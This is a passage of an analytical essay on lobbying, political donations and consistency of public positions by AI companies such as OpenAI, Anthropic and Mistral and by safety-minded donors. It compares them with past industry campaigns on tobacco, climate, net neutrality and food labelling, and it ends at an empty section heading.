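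Amodei's gift, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, makes the condition look weaker. His money went to the part of the network that exists to influence elections, where his company had said its own money must not go. Anyone who attributes Brockman's $25 million to OpenAI has to attribute Amodei's $1 million to Anthropic, especially since a chief executive is more closely identified with a company than its president is. Amodei's gift was much smaller, which affects how much influence it bought but not whether it counts as Anthropic's act.

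Staff donations are weaker evidence of a company's position than executives' donations. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' giving had aligned them with their company's main competitor. That giving can't reasonably be treated as OpenAI's policy, because a researcher doesn't decide what the company lobbies for, and giving against the wishes of the company's president is good evidence of acting alone. An executive who does decide what the company lobbies for has a much weaker claim to be acting as a private citizen on the same subject.

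### When lobbying contradicts a public position

Under Carnstone's framework for responsible lobbying, organizations should be consistent. Consistency is hard to test when the public position is "we support regulation", because almost any request to weaken a bill is compatible with supporting a different one. A fair comparison needs two statements about the same rule, made at about the same time.

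The best-known accusation against OpenAI only partly meets these conditions. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI models above a certain level of capability. The next month Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. The evidence was a white paper in which OpenAI argued to European officials that GPT-3, then its leading language model, was not a high-risk system in itself.

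That classification carries heavy duties under the Act, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied it to systems whose output people could mistake for human work, because it thought a requirement to label such output was enough. The company told Time that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

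OpenAI sent the white paper in September 2022, eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before it released ChatGPT. The positions are also compatible, since a company can want licenses for much more powerful future models and lighter rules for GPT-3. Altman also made a similar objection in public. The month of the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days.

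The remaining problem is one of emphasis. Senators and television viewers heard OpenAI's chief executive ask for regulation, but the company's detailed requests to weaken a real law were in a white paper that the public saw only because a journalist obtained it. OpenAI would have answered most of the criticism by publishing the paper when it sent it.

### Mistral, the code of practice and the request for delay

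In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the EU's AI Act for the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the French developer Mistral and a shareholder in it, and he sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, said that Mistral was defending its business rather than the public interest.

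Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products and leave the underlying models alone, so the company passes a test of consistency. But O's advice to the government also served his financial interest, and nobody could tell whether that interest had shaped the advice.

Mistral's supporters had presented it as Europe's independent alternative to the large American AI companies. In February 2024, shortly after governments had agreed on the text of the AI Act, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. The timing doesn't show that Mistral had been lobbying for Microsoft, but officials who had taken its independence into account would have wanted to know if the two companies were in talks.

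The Act's final text kept binding rules for general-purpose models, and the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with them. The companies' reactions offer a cleaner comparison, because they all concerned one document in one month:

- Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.
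- Google agreed to sign, but warned publicly that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.
- Mistral also agreed to sign. That same month it joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause of the Act's main obligations, including those for general-purpose models.

Meta was the most hostile of the three and the most consistent. A company can meet this standard while opposing every proposed rule, so its consistency is a reason to believe what it says but not to agree with it. Mistral's two positions are harder to reconcile. It could say it was willing to follow the code and only wanted more time for everyone, but signing brought it good publicity for accepting rules it was asking the EU to suspend.

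The request for delay had some success. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The companies had asked for this openly in a letter they signed, which is how they should ask under the standard.

Anthropic did something similar in California in July 2024. After publicly calling for AI regulation, it asked legislators to remove a provision of SB 1047 that would have let the state sue before any harm had occurred. The change would have weakened the bill, but Anthropic made the request in a letter that soon became public, and it was open about how lukewarm its later support for the bill was.

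### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI's record in the United States is less consistent. In August 2025 it asked California to let companies like itself satisfy the state's rules by other means. In spring 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer calls much stronger. On June 3 OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Lehane now calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that state laws set the pattern for a federal law.

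On June 1, two days before the agenda, OpenAI wrote that it supported "strong safety standards" and "public accountability". By then its formal positions matched those words. But it had only just stopped supporting a liability shield, which most people would consider the opposite of accountability, and the statement doesn't mention the shield. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI's position was a settled conviction or a recent concession to unhappy staff.

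In an October interview, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the "lighter touch regulatory stance we advocate for" means accepting that some bad things will happen (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). He excluded catastrophic risks and a serious loss of control to AI from what should be accepted. At the same time, according to ИноСМИ, OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly following Anthropic in supporting new safety requirements.

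These positions are consistent if OpenAI wants strict rules for catastrophic risks and tolerance for lesser harms such as scams. Altman described that policy more frankly than the June statement did. Outsiders can now check the company's lobbying against what he said. If OpenAI's lobbyists try to weaken rules on loss of control, they will be contradicting their chief executive.

### What the companies' policies promise

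In its June statement, OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, had no employee-funded PAC, and had not donated "to political candidates or campaigns". It promised to be transparent if this changed.

The last of those claims is false if "campaigns" includes ballot measures, because OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to its California measure on children and chatbots. OpenAI probably meant candidates' campaigns, which would make the claim accurate. But a statement meant to reassure people about political spending should have mentioned the company's largest known political commitment at the time.

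The statement ends with a promise to argue for OpenAI's views "directly, transparently, and in our own name". OpenAI was holding other groups to a standard that its own child safety coalition had broken less than three months earlier, in the March emails that didn't name the company. OpenAI neither admitted this nor said its practice had changed.

The June post also does not mention 501(c)(4) nonprofits, though Lehane had covered them in a February memo to staff. He told Gold that OpenAI gave to neither PACs nor 501(c)(4)s because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. That reason is sensible and fits the ballot committee, which OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* now has separate sections on such organizations, direct lobbying, and the groups that OpenAI joins.

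For years, Google has published a list of the trade associations and nonprofits that receive the largest contributions from its American policy team. Readers can use the list to check whether a group praising Google's position takes its money. But the list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell a token membership fee from a payment that an organization needs to survive.

OpenAI said briefly in its June statement that its executives act for themselves and that the company has nothing to do with it. That is adequate for an engineer who gives $500 to a congressional candidate, but not for a president who gives $25 million to influence the rules for his company's products, or a chief lobbyist who helps to found the group that spends it. OpenAI could address this without restricting anyone's politics by publishing any advice its policy staff give to political organizations, as it would publish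 a donation, and by saying whether it agrees with a network its leaders have funded. Employees had to ask for the company's position on Leading the Future nine months after the network launched.

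## Whether advocates of regulation meet the same standards

Before either super PAC network existed, philanthropists who feared powerful AI were paying for influence in Washington by funding think tanks, research centers and a program that placed advisers in the government.

### Donors who pay for government advisers

The main donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that works on AI policy. It has also openly paid for advocacy. Its *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* records $423,500 for a think tank's "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety".

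Open Philanthropy's most disputed project is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it incubated. Horizon gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of part-time training, then pays them to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

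Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that. More than $17 million came through three organizations that manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which people give to charity. The filings name these organizations but not the people who chose Horizon as the recipient, so for more than half of the money, outsiders can't trace the source.

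In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes its findings. Fellows worked for the three senators who were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, and for Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had unveiled plans to license AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017. Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain AI companies immediately. Three years later, critics of the same donors usually complain that they want too much regulation.

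The arrangement was legal and fairly easy to discover, although Lazzaro called the influence covert. Horizon publishes a list of its fellows, and its director, Remco Zwetsloot, discussed Open Philanthropy's funding in an interview weeks after the Politico article. But a constituent who met a senator's adviser would have had no reason to ask who paid the adviser's salary. Lobbying reports wouldn't show the arrangement either, because a fellow works for the senator.

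Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the program independently, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. He said Horizon would refuse money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also said some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies. As for ethics clearance, Senate rules allow an outsider to work full-time in an office for more than 90 days only if they agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

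These replies address the fear that donors give the fellows orders, but donors can also influence policy through who is selected. If a dairy foundation placed nutritionists in Congress and chose people who already thought milk was healthy, the nutritionists could receive no instructions, obey every ethics rule and still tilt the advice that members hear. Whether Horizon's selection has this effect is an empirical question. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work include auditing AI tools for fairness and distributing COVID tests, which suggests some variety, but he picked the examples himself.

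The effect could also outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a write-up for potential donors, says that everyone who finished the program stayed in policy or public service. By January 2026 Horizon said it had placed over 150 people in technology policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

Some of the same donors also fund journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI at established outlets, received money from the Future of Life Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor concerned about AI risk, gave the center between $100,000 and $1 million. The fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as their colleagues', so the donors influence how often a newsroom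 covers AI more than they influence the accuracy of its articles.

In September 2026 the same newspaper made a more specific accusation. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied the funding of such groups to Anthropic. Moskovitz did invest early in Anthropic, but "allies" is a vague word, and an early investor in a company doesn't necessarily take instructions from it. The financial tie may soon become much more direct, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity and the company's planned stock market listing would make much of that wealth easy to give away.

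*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises this problem from inside the movement, on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to give their money and time where they will do the most good. The post is about what happens when Anthropic's staff become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee the company. Those organizations might go easy on Anthropic without anyone asking them to. A related worry came up on the same forum in 2023, in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*. A commenter there cited the activist Holly Elmore's view that many of the movement's institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development, for fear of losing influence.

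### The charge that Anthropic wants rules to hurt its rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". Sacks, a venture capitalist who has since launched his own AI super PAC, repeated the charge in August 2026. It has three premises:

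1. The rules that Anthropic supports cost smaller rivals and new entrants more than they cost Anthropic.
2. Anthropic knows this.
3. Anthropic supports the rules for that reason.

The first premise depends on whom the rules cover. The table compares three bills with two proposals that Anthropic wrote. Its details come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework.

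| Bill or proposal | Developers covered |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Over $100 million to train a model or $10 million to fine-tune one, whatever the company's revenue |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 training operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
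| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 training operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | Over 10^25 training operations, and either over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

Nearly all startups fall outside these rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that, under the RAISE Act, a company that only uses other developers' models or builds applications on them is not a frontier developer. Lawfare notes that startups dispute Anthropic's claim to have shielded them. Startups might pay indirectly if developers passed on their compliance costs, but those costs would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

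The premise is more plausible for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that even frontier developers below SB 53's revenue threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model. Some compliance costs are also the same for every company, whatever its size. If a set of rules cost each large developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million. For Anthropic, whose annual revenue was running at about $65 billion last summer, it would be less than 0.02%.

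Anthropic's 2026 framework would also cover a well-funded challenger with almost no sales if it spent over $1 billion a year on research. This has a safety rationale, because a model can be dangerous before it makes money. But because the framework would hold equally capable models to the same standards, a rival's costs would rise just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

On the second premise, Anthropic almost certainly knew that large companies find compliance easier. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) described the law's requirements as practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Anthropic therefore expected the law to change its own practices very little, while developers without such practices would have to adopt them.

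However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company designs its proposals to have the opposite effect. He wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. In August 2026 he said on X that Anthropic tried to slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", for instance by asking for stricter tests of the most capable models. Anthropic's proposed revenue threshold rose from about $100 million to $500 million in a year, which partly supports him because a higher threshold exempts more small companies. He also argued in 2025 that harming startups would make no sense because they are important customers. That is true of startups that build on Claude, but not of those that train competing models.

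The third premise is about motive, and the best public evidence on it is the positions other developers took. In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company that openly backed SB 53, according to The Decoder. If the law had protected large developers from competition, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed it too. Sacks could reply that SB 53 also favored Anthropic over those companies, because Anthropic was already doing what the law required. But OpenAI and Google also published safety frameworks, so the advantage would have been slight.

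Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Amodei in calling for outside testing of frontier models. This fits the capture theory better, because these companies have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process. It also makes Anthropic's position much less distinctive. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under government oversight. A regulator that depends on the industry's money is probably easier to capture, and Amodei has expressed support for Hassabis's idea too.

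Other parts of Anthropic's framework are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Anthropic proposes that complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from liability under state law, and that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework. A company seeking protection would normally want federal rules to shield it from state liability and override state laws. Commercial self-interest could better explain Amodei's calls for tighter controls on chips for China and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) says these methods help Chinese developers build powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's products. Anthropic also has a security argument for these controls, and it gave up revenue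 by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

Researchers who study capture take it seriously but don't treat every regulation as an example of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new ones to keep competitors out.

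The first premise is therefore false for most startups and partly true for a few well-funded challengers. The second is plausible to the same extent. The third is unproven, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would have supported much the same bills.

Even a proven motive would not settle whether the bills are good. A ferry company that already carries lifeboats might campaign for a law requiring every ferry to carry them, hoping to bankrupt a rival. The law would still make the rival's passengers safer. If the bill also required the lifeboats to be orange, and only this company owned orange ones, legislators should delete the color requirement and keep the lifeboats. They could do this without knowing the owner's motive. An owner with good motives could also have asked for orange by mistake.

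Motive matters more when legislators can't check what a company tells them. Anthropic knows things about its unreleased models that no senator can verify, and if it exaggerated their dangers to win stricter rules, legislators couldn't tell from the text of the bill. As a partial remedy, its framework proposes giving independent evaluators access to its most capable models and letting them publish any disagreement.

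### Whether high stakes excuse the same tactics

Some of Anthropic's allies would say that this scrutiny is a distraction and that advocates of regulation should use the same tactics as the industry. The industry's super PACs are already spending heavily, running advertisements on unrelated issues and choosing whatever message works. On this view, advocates who refuse to do the same are more likely to lose, and if advanced AI could kill a great many people, losing a vote on safety could do permanent damage. A somewhat misleading advertisement seems trivial next to a catastrophe of that kind.

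The argument that advocates of regulation may spend money to counter the industry's spending is partly sound. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC to "counteract as much of that as I can", referring to the industry's spending, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its first gift to Public First Action, citing the "vast resources" on the other side, according to Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026). Cohen gave under his own name, so voters could find out who was trying to persuade them. Anyone who accepts that Leading the Future may spend money on elections has to accept that he may too.

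High stakes are a much weaker excuse for secrecy. Transformer, which is broadly sympathetic to AI safety, found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it would not name. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC, although its nonprofit offshoot does not name its own. Cohen told Transformer that his side's arrangement "seems pretty standard". That is probably true, but the importance of a cause doesn't explain why its donors need to be anonymous. The same article reports that a watchdog had raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Alex Bores's campaign and DREAM NYC, a New York super PAC. Those concerns are not proof, but the independence rules apply equally to the allies of safety advocates.

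The line is harder to draw for selective messaging. At a Frame Fellowship event for paid creators, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said he had learned to drop technical terms and tell strangers, "I think we might all die." If he believes that, he is being admirably plain. Drew Spartz, who had put "murder" in a video title to attract viewers, said that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A frightening story can be accurate, but advocates who choose stories for the fear they cause will be tempted to leave out how speculative the stories are.

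Misleading people is also risky, and higher stakes don't make it more likely to work. Suppose an honest campaign has a 40% chance of passing a safety bill. A misleading advertisement would raise the chance to 45% if nobody exposed it, but lower it to 25% if somebody did. The advertisement helps only if the risk of exposure is below 25%, and with reporters and a well-funded opponent examining every claim, the risk is probably higher. This threshold is the same whether the bill would save ten lives or ten million, because the stakes multiply the possible loss as well as the possible gain.

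The damage could also extend beyond one bill. Safety advocates ask the public to believe in dangers that most people can't assess for themselves, so they depend on trust more than the industry does. Transformer argues that Public First Action's criticism of its opponents for hiding their aims is much weaker while its own funding is opaque. Amodei has made a similar point about AI companies, describing the public's dislike of AI as "a crisis of trust" that a glitzy marketing campaign can't fix (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

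Each side also tends to justify its actions by pointing to the other's last move. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Cohen says Leading the Future motivated his donation. The two sides did not escalate equally, since supporting a bill is much milder than assembling a $100 million election fund. But advocates who argue that the other side started it should expect their opponents to make the same argument.

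Opponents of regulation can claim high stakes too. Sacks says that a federal AI regulator would handicap the United States against China, and that AI is "too powerful to centralize". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warns that a handful of companies and governments could control superintelligence. If a sincere belief in catastrophe permitted advocates to run misleading advertisements, it would permit opponents to run them too. The campaign is about whose fears are justified, and voters can't judge that well if both sides are misleading them, even if advocates believe that their own fears are the justified ones.

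### What groups outside both camps say

Some civil-rights and accountability groups think this contest has drawn attention away from other problems. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to the two camps had polarized the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

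The founders of Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability, make a related complaint in Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*. When Anthropic decided that its Mythos model posed a cybersecurity risk, it formed a coalition of large companies. Back Channel's founders want workers and watchdogs included in such efforts, and note that money is "unequal". *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction to AI and the loss of human skills are overlooked risks, and that interest groups influence which dangers regulators put first.

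Anthropic's own framework partly supports these critics. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse, but it has no rules on discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. However, it would leave states free to regulate those subjects, which the broader preemption proposals might not.

There is less evidence that attention to catastrophe has displaced other laws. PolitiFact found in 2025 that most enacted state laws dealt with particular uses of AI, and California legislators worked on children's chatbots and frontier models in the same years. The camps' money may have had a greater effect on Congress, or on which nonprofits can afford staff. Some coalitions have also broadened. Labor unions and a conservative think tank signed a recent declaration calling for human control of AI and accountability for AI companies.

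In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild its Office of Technology Assessment, which would make it less dependent on either camp. Moran works with the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes corporate influence on government. He reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. The office gave members independent advice from 1974 to 1995. Zwetsloot, whose fellows fill some of the gap, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the government needs this expertise "in-house, permanently".

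## How AI campaigning compares with tobacco, climate, net neutrality and crypto

Courts and state investigators later obtained internal papers from several earlier industry campaigns against regulation, so the public knows far more about the conduct of those campaigners than about that of AI campaigners. Critics who accuse AI companies of "tobacco tactics" are relying on the authority of those findings, so it matters what the investigators found.

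### Why tobacco advocacy became fraud

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. On January 4, 1954, the industry ran a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In the advertisement, which Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces, the companies wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health", and promised to fund research under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute".

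The cigarette companies already had evidence against the first claim. By 1954 they had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the trial findings quoted in the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. The department was a party to the case, but the companies had told the appeals court that they were not challenging any findings of fact.

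The promise of independent research was also misleading. Company lawyers directed some of the studies, and the companies cited the results as disinterested science. The founders of one research center designed it to "hide" the industry's involvement. Two tobacco companies funded a supposed learned society on indoor air, and a law firm ran it and handled the bills so that nobody could trace them to the industry. Tobacco companies also paid more than $600 million for the Tobacco Institute, which spent four decades denying that smoking caused disease.

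The government sued in 1999 under a racketeering law best known from organized crime cases, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found most of the companies liable. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the ruling that upheld her main findings, explains what turned their public statements into fraud. The government had to prove three things:

1. The companies had a scheme to get money from consumers through false or misleading statements, and used the mail or broadcasts to carry it out.
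2. The statements concerned something a reasonable person would consider important when deciding whether to smoke.
3. The executives who made or approved the statements intended to deceive. Reckless disregard for the truth was enough.

The third was the hardest to prove. The judges doubted that they could find a company liable by adding together what different employees knew, so they looked for individuals who knew that their own statements were false. In 1971, the president of Philip Morris denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. Most of the evidence was less direct, consisting of research showing a danger, internal memos accepting the research, and a public denial by someone senior enough to know about both. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations had warned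 privately that a court might find "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

The companies replied that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected them because they were trying to influence the government. The appeals court held that the doctrine does not cover deliberate falsehoods, and that the companies had aimed these at smokers anyway. Kessler had excluded six instances of testimony to Congress, and the appeals court saw no need to decide whether she was right. The case therefore didn't settle whether a company commits fraud by lying only to legislators.

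R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Supreme Court that the ruling had stretched fraud law to cover "public policy opinions" and lobbying. But the companies had made false statements about a product to the people buying it. The objection would be serious if they had only argued that tobacco taxes were too high. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

The tobacco companies never had to repay their profits. The government had asked for $280 billion, but an appeals court ruled that the racketeering law allowed only "forward looking" remedies in such a case, according to FindLaw. Judge Kessler then ordered the companies instead to publish corrections, open their documents to the public and stop calling cigarettes "light".

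### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition was an industry group that opposed mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. Brulle (2022) says in *Advocating inaction* that it contested climate science, commissioned economic studies, ran publicity campaigns and lobbied. Its 1997 budget was $1.68 million, according to tax records cited in Powerbase's *Global Climate Coalition*, while the Tobacco Institute had spent an average of about $15 million a year.

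In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, who worked for the oil company Mobil, drafted a guide to climate science for the Global Climate Coalition. He wrote that the scientific basis for the potential impact of human emissions on climate "is well established and cannot be denied". According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, the document became public only because car companies and dealers later sued over vehicle emission rules, which allowed their opponents to demand evidence.

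Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry* quotes the Global Climate Coalition's bulletin from the same month as this draft. The bulletin told readers that "no credible scientific evidence exists" that humans had caused climatic changes, and cited some of the same dissenting scientists whose arguments Bernstein had just called unconvincing. This is a better example than the one in DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, which contrasts the draft with a coalition paper stating that the role of greenhouse gases was "not well understood". That paper dates from the early 1990s, so a draft from 1995 can't show what the coalition knew when it published the paper.

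Even these two documents don't flatly contradict each other. Bernstein was writing about what emissions could do, and he listed the remaining uncertainties, while the bulletin was about changes that had already happened. The coalition clearly misled its readers by citing scientists its own expert didn't believe, but the evidence that it lied is weaker than the evidence against the tobacco companies, and no court has found it liable.

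Its other messages are more like the arguments against AI bills. A 1995 communications plan, described in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, included "loss of jobs, higher energy costs, diminished competitiveness". Opponents of SB 1047 warned that companies would leave California and that China would take the lead. This resemblance is poor evidence of bad faith, because regulation sometimes eliminates jobs and an honest opponent would say so.

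### Forged letters and fake comments

In June 2009 the House was about to vote on a bill to limit carbon emissions. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a coal industry group, had hired a public relations firm, which subcontracted Bonner & Associates to collect letters from community groups. Bonner gave the job to a temporary employee. Within hours the employee had forged five letters from a local branch of the NAACP, according to *Statement of Chairman Edward J. Markey* (2009).

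Markey was hardly a neutral investigator, since he had co-written the climate bill, but the coal group admitted the forgeries. Its president, Steve Miller, told Congress that Bonner had sent 58 letters to seven members, and that 12 of the letters were false and two more were doubtful (Miller, 2009, *Testimony of Steve Miller*). The group learned of the problem two days before the vote and passed on an instruction for Bonner to warn the members, but it never checked that he had. The members found out only after voting.

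The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote* reports that the bill passed by 219 votes to 212. Of the three members who had received forged letters, only Tom Perriello of Virginia voted for it. If he had voted against it, the bill would still have passed, 218 to 213.

Miller said that neither his group nor its main contractor had known about the forgeries beforehand. The group reprimanded and fined three executives, including Miller, refused to pay Bonner, and began requiring contractors to verify every letter. Markey also accused the group of spending millions on unreported "shadow lobbying". The group defended its reports, according to Roll Call (2009). Much of the omission may have been legal, because federal law does not require most grassroots lobbying to be reported.

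In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received over 22 million public comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). An industry group, Broadband for America, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign in which contractors generated 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 49 cents each. According to its internal documents, the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

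Law&Crime reports that the contractors were supposed to find real supporters by offering rewards, which ranged from discounted children's movies to trials of "male enhancement products". Nearly all of the contractors made up the responses instead, and one comment used the name of a man who had been dead for seven years.

More than half of the fake comments opposed repealing net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and another 1.6 million came from sources that investigators couldn't identify. Citing the episode only against the broadband industry leaves these comments out.

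The contractors paid $4.4 million in 2021, and three more paid $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The broadband companies paid nothing because the attorney general had no evidence that they knew directly about the fraud, though she did find that the campaign's organizers had "ignored several significant red flags" (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). At least under New York law, a client that hires contractors and asks few questions can therefore benefit from a fraud without being liable for it.

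### The grocery companies' anonymous account

In 2013 Washington State voters narrowly rejected Initiative 522, which would have required labels on genetically engineered food. The Grocery Manufacturers Association had collected over $14 million from members including PepsiCo, Nestlé and Coca-Cola for a "Defense of Brands" account, and had given $11 million of it to the campaign against the measure. State filings listed only the association as the donor, according to the Washington State Attorney General.

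The state sued and obtained the association's minutes, which recorded that the account would "provide anonymity and eliminate state filing requirements for contributing members". The minutes are unusually direct evidence of intent. In 2016 a judge set the penalty at $6 million and tripled it to $18 million because the concealment was deliberate.

CEO Update's *Washington high court upholds $18M fine against grocery group* reports that the state's highest court upheld the fine in 2022 by five votes to four. The association's lawyer responded that partisan politics had tainted the process and that the ruling would discourage political speech, according to a news story republished by Washington Courts. The association then agreed to drop a further appeal, apologize and pay $9 million, half the fine, the Washington State Attorney General announced. A third of the payment was to go to food charities.

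This may still have been the largest campaign finance penalty in American history, but it was a weak deterrent. Nearly nine years after the campaign, the association paid about 82 cents for every dollar it had given. A group that expected a one in three chance of getting caught would have expected to pay about 27 cents on the dollar. Some companies would accept that price to keep their names out of an unpopular fight.

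### What Fairshake's money achieved

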